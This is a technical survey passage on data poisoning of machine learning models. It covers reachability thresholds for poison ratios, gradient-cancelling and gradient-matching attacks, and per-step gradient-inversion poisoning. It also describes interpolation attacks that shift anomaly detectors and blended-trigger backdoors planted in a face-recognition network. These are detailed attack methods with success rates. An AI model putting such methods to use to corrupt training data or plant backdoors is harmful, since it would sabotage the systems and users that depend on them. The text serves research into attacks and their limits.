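Let $g(\mu)$ be the average gradient of the loss over the clean data, computed at the target parameters $w$, and let $g(\nu)$ be the average over the poison. The target is reachable if some permissible poison satisfies

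$$(1-\lambda)\,g(\mu) + \lambda\,g(\nu) = 0$$

The KKT attack of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang uses this same cancellation to search for poison, while Lu and colleagues ask when a solution exists at all. In terms of the poison ratio $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes

$$g(\nu) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,g(\mu)$$

The poison's average gradient must point exactly opposite to the clean data's average gradient and be $1/\varepsilon$ times as long, where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. At a ratio of 3%, that is about 33 times as long. Whether this is possible depends on how large a single example's gradient can be, and the answer differs between regression and classification.

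If an attacker can reach a target model with one share of poison, they can also reach it with any larger share. Suppose poisoning 10% of the training set is enough to produce the target, and the attacker gains control of 20%. Half of that 20% can repeat the old poison and the other half can imitate the clean data, which gives the same mixture as before and therefore the same trained model. This argument requires that the attacker may submit clean-looking examples and may combine any two permitted kinds of poison, as Lu and colleagues assume.

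The set of reachable targets therefore grows with $\lambda$. With no poison, it contains only models at which the clean gradient is zero. When $\lambda$ is 1, the attacker controls all the data and can reach any model that some permissible dataset would produce. This is the setting of research on "unlearnable examples", where, for instance, data owners alter the whole training set to stop others from training useful models on it. Some targets remain out of reach even then, because no permissible data make their gradient zero.

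### Least squares: any share is enough

Least-squares regression predicts a number $y$ by minimising $\tfrac12(y-w^\top x)^2$. The gradient for one example is

$$(w^\top x - y)\,x$$

which is the prediction error multiplied by the features. If features and labels can take any value, this product can be any vector, because the features set its direction and the error adjusts its length. The attacker can therefore cancel any clean gradient with any positive share of poison. Regularisation makes no difference, since at a fixed target the penalty only adds another fixed vector to cancel. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, points out that a single poisoned example is enough, however many clean ones there are.

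A lower poison ratio requires more extreme poison. Lu and colleagues tested five ratios on a small artificial regression dataset. They reached the target every time, but the lower the ratio, the further the poisoned points lay from the clean data. If the learner rejects values outside a fixed range, there is therefore again a minimum ratio needed to reach the target. When no permissible example has a gradient longer than $M$ at the target, the poison ratio must be at least $\|g(\mu)\|/M$.

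Statisticians already knew that least squares has a breakdown point of zero, which means that even a tiny share of bad data can push its estimate arbitrarily far. Lu and colleagues show a stronger result, that the attacker can also choose exactly where the estimate ends up.

Hoang's main theorem concerns a learner that uses the geometric median of the gradients, instead of their average, as a defence. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, so one enormous gradient can't move it far. With $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples, an attacker can still make any target a stationary point, where training would stay if it got there, provided the model has at least $169H^2/P^2$ parameters. With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, that is about 1.7 million parameters.

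The defence fails because only the direction of each gradient affects whether the median is zero. In a model with very many parameters, honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel. Poisoned examples that the target fits perfectly have zero gradient at the target, and enough of them keep the median at zero. The theorem assumes that honest features are equally likely to point in any direction, which is rarely true of real data. As stated, it also requires about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters.

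### Logistic regression: a limit on each example's pull

For a classifier trained with logistic loss, extreme poison doesn't help in the same way. Let $t$ be an example's margin under the target model. Taking the inner product of the example's gradient with $w$, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, gives

$$\langle w, g\rangle = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

The example pulls the weights outward, towards a larger multiple of $w$, if the value is negative, and inward, towards zero, if it is positive.

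Moving a poisoned example further out increases its margin, but the target model then fits it better, so the slope of its loss shrinks. The outward pull is 0.19 at a margin of 0.5, peaks at 0.278 at a margin of about 1.28, and then falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3 and 0.03 at 5. No example can pull outward by more than 0.278, whatever its features and label.

The exact height of this peak is $W(1/e)$, where Lambert's W function $W(z)$ is the number $u$ for which $u e^u = z$. The slope of $t/(1+e^t)$ is zero at the peak, which gives $(t-1)e^{t-1} = 1/e$ and so $t-1 = W(1/e)$. The height there also equals $t-1$.

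The limit on each example becomes a limit on the attack if the cancellation condition is multiplied by $w$:

$$\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle = -\varepsilon\,\langle w, g(\nu)\rangle \;\le\; \varepsilon\,W(1/e)$$

The left side is the average inward pull of the clean data on the target, and the right side is the most that the poison can do to offset it. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the reachability threshold:

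$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\; 0\right\}$$

Suppose the inner product $\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle$ is 0.05. Then $\tau$ is 0.05 divided by 0.278, or about 0.18, which is a poison share of about 15%. With 10,000 clean examples, an attacker would need roughly 1,800 poisoned ones.

Clean examples that the target confidently misclassifies raise the threshold most. One misclassified by a margin of 3 pulls inward by 2.86, so offsetting it takes more than ten poisoned examples. Clean examples that the target classifies correctly pull outward and help the attacker. If the outward pulls outweigh the inward pulls in total, the threshold is zero and any positive share of poison is enough, as in regression.

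When features are unlimited, the threshold $\tau$ is exact, meaning that suitable poison always exists at or above it. Lu and colleagues prove this by placing all the poison along the direction of the clean gradient, which leaves only one number to solve for. When features are limited, the attacker still needs at least $\tau$ and may need more. A penalty on large weights raises the requirement further because it pulls the weights toward zero.

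The bound also shows that Hoang's paper is wrong to extend the single-example result to logistic regression. One example among 10,000 can offset an average inward pull of at most 0.00003. In addition, Hoang's formula for the poisoned example does not in general produce the required gradient.

Other common classification losses also have thresholds, with different constants. The largest outward pull is 1 for the hinge loss of a support vector machine and about 0.37 for the exponential loss used in AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. Lu and colleagues also construct a loss with no outward pull. With this loss, any share of poison can produce a target that classifies all the clean data correctly, but no amount can produce one that misclassifies any clean example. They note that nobody would sensibly train with this loss.

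### Confident targets need more poison

The threshold depends on the target's confidence as well as the labels it predicts. Lu and colleagues show this with three clean points on a line, positive at −1 and 1 and negative at 0. The best logistic model ignores position and gives every point a two-thirds chance of being positive.

A target with twice the clean model's weights labels every point as the clean model does, but with 80% confidence. Its threshold is about 0.67, so the attacker has to add two examples to the original three. With two more positive examples at the middle point, four of the five are positive, which is 80%. A target with half the clean model's weights also predicts the same labels, but its threshold is zero.

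An attacker who cares only about labels can therefore lower the threshold by shrinking the target's weights. In a test with the three points at a ratio of 0.52, the search for poison failed on the doubled target at every learning rate the researchers tried. It succeeded immediately when they divided that target's weights by 1.1, which lowered its threshold to about 0.51. On images of handwritten digits, halving the weights of a logistic target lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54.

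As the weights of any target shrink towards zero, so does its threshold, but its predicted labels stay the same. The threshold is therefore a limited guide to accuracy. If the features are unbounded, an attacker with any positive share of poison can produce a logistic classifier that gets every clean example wrong, as long as its confidence is low. This may require poison very far from the clean data, which limits on the features could rule out.

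Earlier work in statistics found a similar asymmetry. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) describes how adding five or ten outliers to one class shrinks a logistic model's slope towards zero, which it calls "implosion breakdown", and proposes a more robust estimator.

The formula above explains why a few outliers can erase much of what a logistic model has learned, while making it confidently wrong takes many poisoned examples. An example's outward pull can't exceed 0.278, but its inward pull grows without limit as the model gets the example more badly wrong.

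### The OR experiment

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a small dataset of 200 examples, made by repeating each of the four input pairs of the logical OR function 50 times with a little random noise. A logistic classifier trained on the clean data gets all of them right. The classifier has only two weights, so they could lay out a grid of targets, all with 0% accuracy, and compute the threshold for each.

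They then ran gradient cancelling at a range of poison ratios. This search adjusts the poisoned features until the clean and poisoned gradients offset each other. After retraining, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the ratio reached the target's threshold. The gradient left over at the target also shrank as the ratio rose, with a clear change at the threshold.

The results were similar on an artificial dataset with ten features and on pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s, but the match became looser as the number of features grew. Lu and colleagues think this is mainly because poison becomes harder to find. The theorem implies that attacks below the threshold fail, but an attack above it may fail only because the search missed poison that exists.

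### More classes and neural networks

A classifier with more than two classes has a separate set of weights for each class, which together form a matrix. For the usual cross-entropy loss with $c$ classes, Lu and colleagues derive

$$\tau(c) = \max\left\{\frac{\langle W, G(\mu)\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big(\tfrac{c-1}{e}\big)},\; 0\right\}$$

Here $W$ is the target's weight matrix, $G(\mu)$ is the average clean gradient in the same matrix form, and $\mathcal{W}$ is Lambert's function. With two classes, the constant is again 0.278. It grows with the number of classes because many wrong answers can together have a lot of probability even when the right answer is well ahead of each one, so the loss still has a substantial slope at a large margin.

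| Classes | Largest outward pull of one example | Threshold if the inner product is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 3.15 | 0.016 |

With more than two classes, a ratio above the threshold no longer guarantees that the target is reachable. The full condition requires every entry in a matrix of gradients to cancel, but the formula tests only one number computed from that matrix, so poison can pass the test while some entries remain unbalanced.

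For a neural network, the threshold is only a minimum. The network's last layer is a linear classifier that works on features computed by the earlier layers, so the same bound applies to it. But the gradients of the earlier layers also have to cancel, and the bound doesn't cover them. An attacker also can't choose the last layer's features freely, because the network has to produce them from an actual input.

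In their tests on image models, Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant even for datasets with 10 or 200 classes because it predicted the results better. This makes their thresholds higher than the proven ones, by a factor of about 4 for 10 classes and about 11 for 200. An attack could therefore reach its target below these thresholds without contradicting the theorem.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies the multi-class bound to attacks on single test pictures. Its targets are networks changed just enough to misclassify one picture, so they still fit the clean data well and their thresholds are very low. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average thresholds ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0034, or roughly 20 to 170 of the 50,000 training pictures. For eight of the ten classes, the hardest wrong label to induce had a higher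 average threshold than the easiest. But thresholds varied so much between pictures that the standard deviation always exceeded the average.

The paper also prints the constant as $\mathcal{W}(c-1/e)$ instead of $\mathcal{W}((c-1)/e)$. If the researchers computed with the printed version, the correct thresholds would be about 56% higher.

In practice, attacks on single pictures face limits that the threshold doesn't account for. In these experiments, the attacker could change training pictures only in ways too small for a person to notice. On ten pictures that clean networks classified reliably throughout training, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, which suggests that the poison ratio was not the only obstacle.

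### Damage below the threshold

Like the lower bound of Suya and colleagues, the threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, not to the damage an attacker wants. Reviewers objected that an early draft of the paper by Lu and colleagues blurred this distinction. In their replies, *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues agreed that an attack can succeed without producing a particular target, and they added "Model-Targeted" to the title. They also acknowledged that a ratio below the threshold might cause a similar loss of accuracy. In their own results, a logistic classifier for handwritten digits lost 23 percentage points of accuracy at a ratio of 3%, although the threshold for its target was 115%.

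Turning the threshold into a limit on damage would require finding the lowest threshold among all models that are bad enough. Lu and colleagues allow for such a set of targets in their definition but note that searching it may not be feasible. For logistic regression with unlimited features, shrinking the weights brings the lowest threshold down to zero, so any useful limit on lost accuracy requires restricting the poison.

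Other researchers directly study how much damage a fixed amount of poison can do. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* keeps every feature between 0 and 1, fixes the number and labels of the poisoned examples, and looks for the features that most increase the loss on the clean data. The attacks it found reduced performance on most of eight datasets without using a target model. Proving that no more damaging attack existed was much harder, even with a formulation that gave the solver tighter bounds. Suya and colleagues could mathematically describe the most damaging attack on a linear classifier for data that follow bell curves, but real datasets are rarely that simple.

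The reviewers also asked how the threshold relates to older results in learning theory. Besides malicious noise, learning theorists study nasty noise, in which the attacker can remove examples as well as add them. One result is that, for almost any type of classifier, there is a data distribution on which corrupting a fraction $\eta$ of the examples makes it impossible to guarantee a test error below $2\eta$. On such a distribution, corrupting 3% of the data would rule out any guarantee of an error below 6%.

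Lu and colleagues replied that the distributions behind this result are contrived. They contain only two distinct points, and the attacker flips their labels. Real datasets are far more complex, and most of the attacks in their paper leave labels unchanged and aim for particular parameters instead of a test error. The older result shows that some dataset is vulnerable whatever the learner does, while the threshold gives the minimum amount of poison needed to reach one target on a given dataset.

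One experiment replaced clean examples with poison instead of adding poison to the clean data. At a ratio of 3%, replacement reduced accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point more than addition did, on three models of handwritten digits. The replaced examples were chosen at random, and an attacker who removed the most important ones might do more damage.

### Where training ends

A neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, so a zero gradient at the target does not guarantee that training ends there. Some of these points are minima that training never approaches from its starting weights. Others are not minima, so a small disturbance would move the parameters away. Lu and colleagues told reviewers that a necessary and sufficient condition for neural networks would be too hard to compute. Lu's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in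 the Wild* (2025), restates the theory with the same limitation.

An alternative is to follow the training process itself, as *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does. It computes bounds on the parameters that training can reach when an attacker may alter the data by a limited amount. It tests how tight these bounds are by comparing them with simple attacks that push chosen parameters in a chosen direction at every training step. The bounds depend on the training procedure, whereas the reachability threshold depends only on the clean data, the loss and the target.

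The threshold also assumes that the attacker chooses the poison once, before training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who can see the model's current weights and send new poison at every step. This might happen when many participants train a model together. The attacker works out a gradient that would harm the model, then looks for examples that produce a similar gradient.

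This attack reduced neural networks for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poison. The result does not conflict with the theorem, because the poison changes as the model changes. The attacker only has to keep pushing the model away from good parameters throughout training, and does not have to make one fixed mixture of data balance at a target.

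## Reaching target models in neural networks

A neural network's training can stop at many different points, so an attacker who chooses the poison in advance must do more than cancel the gradient at the target model.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, consider the set of all models that fit the poisoned data well. Different starting weights, training algorithms and network designs lead to different models in this set, and poison built against one may have little effect on another. Networks with different parameters can also behave identically. Reordering the units within a layer changes the list of parameters but not the network's outputs, so a retrained network can behave exactly like the target even if its parameters are far from the target's.

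Tracing the effect of each poisoned example through training also takes a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that looked two training steps ahead on 24 networks, required the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data. He and colleagues trained each of their own networks for 160 passes.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats the attacker's two-level problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The resulting attack, TGDA, uses no target model. At a poison ratio of 3%, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, by 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network lost only 1.11 points on the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

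### Making a target by corrupting parameters

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the damage was so small because the attacks were poor or because no data could do much more. They therefore tested the effect of overwriting a network's parameters directly, without poisoned data. They took their method from *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which was partly concerned with networks running on unreliable hardware. The method uses the gradient to find parameter changes that raise the loss, while keeping the corrupted model within a set distance of the clean one. Lu and colleagues express this distance relative to the size of the clean parameters, so a limit of 0.5 allows a change up to half as large as the parameters.

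The next table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on MNIST. For TGDA, it also shows how far the poison moved the parameters.

| Model | TGDA, 3% poison (relative change) | Corruption, limit 0.1 | Corruption, limit 0.5 | Corruption, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 (2.45) | 2.63 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 (0.55) | 0.99 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 (0.74) | 0.44 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

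TGDA moved the logistic model's weights by more than twice their original size but lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points. A well-chosen change to the weights, about a fifth as large, lowered accuracy by more than 22 points. The poison moved the parameters far, but evidently in directions that did little harm.

Oddly, in the same tests, random changes did far more damage than gradient-guided ones at a limit of 0.1. The convolutional network lost 27.13 points with random changes and 0.44 with guided ones. At a limit of 1, the guided changes did slightly more damage to all three models. The corrupted models are therefore damaging targets, but not always the most damaging ones within the limit.

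A more damaging target also needs more poison. As the limit on corruption rises, the corrupted model fits the clean data worse and the threshold $\tau$ goes up. Lu and colleagues therefore did not target the most damaging networks. They set the limit at 0.5 for most targets and at 1 only for logistic regression on MNIST. Before searching for any poison, they could also use $\tau$ to discard targets that were unreachable with a given budget.

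### Gradient cancelling

Once the target is fixed, gradient cancelling looks for poison that solves

$$\min_{\nu}\;\; \tfrac12\,\big\|\,g(\mu)+\varepsilon\,g(\nu)\,\big\|^2$$

As before, $g(\mu)$ is the average clean gradient at the target, $g(\nu)$ is the average poisoned gradient there, and $\varepsilon$ is the poison ratio. The expression is zero exactly when the two gradients cancel. Otherwise, its value measures how far the target is from being a stopping point. The target stays fixed during the search, so the attacker can test a candidate set of poison without retraining the network.

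The method refines the KKT attack of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang and works with any differentiable loss. The problem is convex if the attacker can choose any examples in any proportions. In practice, the search adjusts the features of a fixed number of examples, which is not a convex problem for a neural network. The search can therefore get stuck before the gradients cancel, even when suitable poison exists.

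Lu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. TinyImageNet, the largest of their datasets, has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The losses in the table are in percentage points.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Lost at ε = 3% | Lost at ε = 10% | Lost at ε = 100% | Lost at ε = τ | Lost by direct corruption | τ (as a share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
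| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 70.87 | 1.15 (53%) |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 20.03 | 2.48 (71%) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 24.78 | 0.98 (49%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 21.69 | 1.29 (56%) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 24.77 | 1.08 (52%) |

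The poisoned models were nearly as inaccurate as the corrupted ones at a ratio equal to $\tau$. But reaching that ratio requires poisoning between about half and 71% of the training set, which someone who contributes a few files to a large collection cannot do.

Much of the accuracy loss occurs with far less poison than it takes to reach the target. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning ratio of 3% lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, nearly two-thirds of the drop from direct corruption. Using 43 times as much poison lowered it by only another 6.25 points. An attacker who only wants to make the model less accurate therefore has little reason to add enough poison to reach the target.

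With 3% poisoned data, gradient cancelling did more than twice as much damage to the photograph classifiers as TGDA. With equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, the gap on CIFAR-10 almost closed, at 18.33 points for gradient cancelling and 17.21 for TGDA. Training started from the same random weights for every attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary with other starting weights, which is the main worry with neural networks.

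They also tested what happens below the threshold. On MNIST, they kept the poison ratio at 100% and tried targets with increasingly high $\tau$. When $\tau$ exceeded the ratio, the leftover gradient stopped falling before it reached zero, as the theory predicts.

### How to read the thresholds

The values of $\tau$ in the table use the two-class constant. With the smaller bound that Lu and colleagues proved for more than two classes, the minimum ratio of poisoned to clean data is about 33% for the CIFAR-10 target and about 10% for the TinyImageNet target, or roughly 25% and 9% of the combined data.

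One of their own experiments suggests that the two-class threshold is not a true minimum. They took a logistic model that TGDA had produced on MNIST with a ratio of 100% and used it as a target for gradient cancelling. The model's two-class threshold is 2.33, more than twice the ratio TGDA used. Unless the training run that produced the model stopped well short of a zero gradient, this threshold must be too high. The proved bound for ten classes is about 0.59, which is consistent with the ratio TGDA used.

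Halving a target's weights lowers its threshold and also made the attacks more damaging. At a ratio of 3%, the loss rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for the logistic model and from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional network. At a ratio of 100%, the logistic model lost 79.55 points, 8.68 more than the target, so the induced model was not the target.

The MNIST results also depend on letting the search push pixel values outside the range found in the clean data, which produces images that no camera or scanner would. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the damage fell by roughly 40 to 60%. With clipping and a poisoning ratio of 3%, the logistic model lost 11.28 points and the convolutional network lost 5.87. Clipping is a mild restriction, and many systems that accept images would impose it automatically.

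### Matching directions instead of cancelling

Gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, has the narrower aim of making a network give one particular test picture a chosen wrong label. The attacker may alter a small fraction of the training pictures, but only in ways too slight for a person to notice, and the labels stay correct.

If the attacker could simply add the test picture to the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the network the mistake. Geiping and colleagues imitate the effect of that forbidden example. Let $a$ be the gradient that it would produce, and let $p$ be the combined gradient of the altered pictures. The attack minimises

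$$1-\frac{\langle a,\,p\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. Each update that helps the network fit the altered pictures then also makes the wrong answer more likely.

Geiping and colleagues match only the gradient's direction because its length varies enormously during training, and no fixed set of pictures could match that length throughout. They prove that the loss on the wrong answer falls at every step if the overall training gradient stays aligned with $a$ and the steps are short enough. If the alignment also stays above some fixed level from a certain point on, the gradient of that loss shrinks to zero.

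This guarantee has two gaps. First, the attack adjusts the images using the parameters of a single network trained on clean data, whereas the proof needs alignment at almost every point that the victim's training passes through. Geiping and colleagues call this their strongest assumption. In a test with a ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while on clean data it turned negative. Second, a zero gradient only means that the loss on the wrong answer has levelled off, which could happen while the network still gives the right answer.

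Gradient matching does not lead a model to particular parameters, because a perfect cosine similarity fixes only the direction of the poisoned gradient, and reaching a target also requires the right length. Lu and colleagues compared gradient matching with gradient cancelling on a small regression problem. Gradient cancelling reached the same target at every poison ratio, while gradient matching reached a different model at each ratio.

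They also adapted gradient matching to lower overall accuracy by reversing the loss so that it rewards wrong answers. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.01 points, less than half the drop caused by gradient cancelling. Gradient matching was not designed for this purpose, and it is much more effective against single images.

Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against newly trained ResNet-18 networks in a standard test on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training pictures altered. Four earlier attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on any of the three network designs tested. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, Geiping and colleagues altered one picture in 2,000 and succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 80% of attempts. They estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet,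 while gradient matching took less than four hours.

Success depended heavily on how the victim trained the model. Poison designed on a ResNet-18 worked only 8% of the time on VGG11, a rather different network, but designing it on several kinds of network at once raised this to 35%. In another test, randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures, a routine step, cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it recovered to 91.25% when the attacker allowed for that step in advance. Against a commercial Google service whose workings the researchers couldn't see, the wrong label ranked first in one of five runs and among the top five labels in every run.

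*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The attacker chooses a harmful target model that stays close to the clean model, then uses gradient matching to steer training towards it.

### Recovering data from harmful gradients

The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025) sends new poisoned data at every training step. It turns harmful gradients into images using a method from privacy research, where an eavesdropper tries to reconstruct private images from the gradient they produced.

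There may be no picture that produces a given harmful gradient, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of only 3,072 numbers and a network usually has far more parameters. The attacker therefore uses the picture with the closest gradient they can find. An eavesdropper trying to reconstruct a picture from its gradient, by contrast, knows that such a picture exists.

Of the three kinds of harmful gradient tested, only one did serious damage at 1% poison. It was the average honest gradient shifted by a multiple of the normal variation between examples. Three of the four training runs using it collapsed, even though every poisoned picture had valid pixel values.

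Those runs used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each update, the attack mainly slowed training. At 1% poison, the network's best accuracy on held-out data fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. At 20% it stayed above 61%, though the network took up to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. Having to produce gradients through pictures weakened the attack, since attackers who could send gradients directly reduced the same network to random guessing under Adam with a share of 1%.

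The attack assumes a great deal of access. The attacker knows the network's current weights and the rule for updating them, and has a separate set of similar pictures, but does not have the clean pictures in the next training batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now.

The 1% figure is also hard to compare with the ratios for gradient cancelling because it applies to each batch, and the poison is new every time. Over 50 passes of training, the attacker would supply about half as many different poisoned pictures as there are clean ones. The attack also weakened when the poisoned pictures had to stay close to real ones. In their 2024 preprint, Bouaziz and colleagues add that the size of the attacker's dataset seemed to matter little once it was large enough, but they did not test pictures from a different source.

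### Why some inputs are harder to poison

Studies of attacks on single inputs usually report an average over randomly chosen targets, which hides large differences between targets. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to induce each of the nine wrong labels with 1% poison. The 2026 revision, retitled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, reports an average success rate of 78.94%. In 58.67% of cases the attack worked in all eight attempts, and in 17.44% it worked less than 40% of the time.

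Xu and colleagues propose three ways to predict the difficulty without carrying out an attack. One is to train many clean networks and count how often they classify the input correctly, from the first pass through the data to the last:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=y\}$$

Here $f_{m,n}(x)$ is the label that network $m$ gives the input $x$ after training pass $n$, and $y$ is the correct label. The measure is called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) because it averages over all of training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 passes. Inputs that networks learn early and reliably were expected to be the hardest to poison.

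The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 planes with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Clean networks often misclassify some of these easier targets without any attack. When the researchers compared different wrong labels, they removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted.

The network's behavior during training mattered more to the attack's success than its final confidence. In one comparison, the network finished training with over 99.8% confidence in the right label for both a group of planes with high EPA and a group with lower EPA. The attack succeeded on 46.8% of the high-EPA group and 90.5% of the lower-EPA group.

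EPA identifies unusually easy or hard targets better than it ranks ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, though it reached −0.511 for another attack. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where one attack succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA targets and 25.0% of low-EPA ones, even though high-EPA targets should be harder to attack. The researchers attribute this to networks that had not learned the data well, with only 500 pictures per class.

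The amount of poison also affects how often attacks succeed. For pictures of dogs, attacks with 1% poison nearly always worked, whatever the EPA. At 0.1%, the success rate was 26.3% for high-EPA pictures and 66.2% for low-EPA ones.

The 2026 revision argues that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest inputs. That test is right for an attacker who needs to change the model's answer for one particular picture. But an attacker who can use any of several pictures can choose an easy one, so even the average result understates the danger from that attacker.

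EPA also takes no account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The second predictor, poisoning distance, does:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\; f(x;\,w_c-\eta\,g)=y_p\}$$

In this formula, $w_c$ is the clean model, $y_p$ is the label the attacker wants, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss for that label. The calculation finds the shortest single step that changes the model's prediction, moving the parameters in the direction that makes this label more likely. It requires the finished model but not the training data. $\delta$ is a multiplier, not a distance, because the parameters move by $\delta$ times the length of $g$.

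That step also produces a target model, and the third predictor is the minimum poison budget $\tau$ needed to reach it. Among inputs with similar EPA, both $\delta$ and $\tau$ separated easy targets from hard ones better than EPA did.

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong labels that were hardest and easiest to induce. In eight classes, the average poisoning distance $\delta$ was larger for the harder label, as expected. For ships, it was 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.085 for the easiest. For horses, both $\delta$ and the minimum budget $\tau$ were larger for the easier label, which attacks induced 87% of the time, than for the harder one, which they induced 69% of the time.

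## Interpolating from clean examples to attack examples

Gradient cancelling and gradient matching prepare all the poison before training begins. But many systems retrain repeatedly on new data and discard anything that looks wrong. If an attacker submits the final attack example at the start, such a system rejects it. Interpolation avoids this by building examples that lie between a clean example and the attack example.

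Consider a detector that watches one sensor. The sensor normally reads 0, the detector predicts 0, and it raises an alert when a reading differs from the prediction by more than 0.2. The attacker wants it to accept a reading of 1. An interpolated reading is

$$x(s) = (1-s)\,x_{\text{clean}} + s\,x_{\text{attack}}$$

where $s$ runs from 0, the clean reading, to 1, the attack. A reading of 1 raises an alert, so the operator never trains on it. A reading of 0.2 raises none. If retraining on it moves the prediction to 0.1, the detector will accept a reading of up to 0.3 next time.

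The attacker can't keep shifting the prediction indefinitely, because the detector must also keep accepting normal readings. Once the prediction reaches 0.2, a normal reading of 0 is as far away as the threshold allows, and the highest reading the detector accepts is 0.4. Any more poison would set off alerts on normal data. So if a detector always makes the same prediction, the attacker can get it to accept a false reading at most twice the threshold away from the normal one, however small the steps. To go further, the attacker needs a detector whose prediction depends on its input, such as a neural network, so that it can predict one value in normal operation and another during the attack.

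### Blending images

Attackers mixed examples in fixed proportions before anyone tried it on these detectors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used the same weighted average to plant a backdoor in a face-recognition network. They overlaid a pattern, which served as the trigger, on ordinary photographs:

$$x' = \alpha\,k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

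Here $k$ is the pattern, $x$ is the photograph, and $\alpha$ is the pattern's opacity. Every blended photograph got the label of one chosen person. Low opacity in the training pictures makes the pattern hard for people to notice, and the attacker can use a higher opacity when showing a picture to the trained network.

Chen and colleagues blended one pattern at 2% opacity into 115 photographs and added them to about 600,000 clean ones. The trained network then gave the attacker's label to 37% of new photographs that carried the pattern at 10% opacity, and to 83% at 20% opacity. With 577 poisoned photographs, these rates rose to 93% and 99.9%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed above 97%, close to the 97.83% of a network trained only on clean photographs.

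The poisoned photographs had more influence than their tiny share of the data suggests. Training drew the same number of pictures for each person in every pass, so the poisoned photographs competed to be drawn only with the chosen person's own pictures.

Higher opacity in training did not always make the attack more successful. With a second pattern and 577 poisoned photographs, raising the training opacity from 10% to 20% cut the success rate on faint test patterns from 28% to 7%, although strong test patterns worked almost every time at both training opacities. The network apparently learned to respond to the pattern at roughly its training strength or above.

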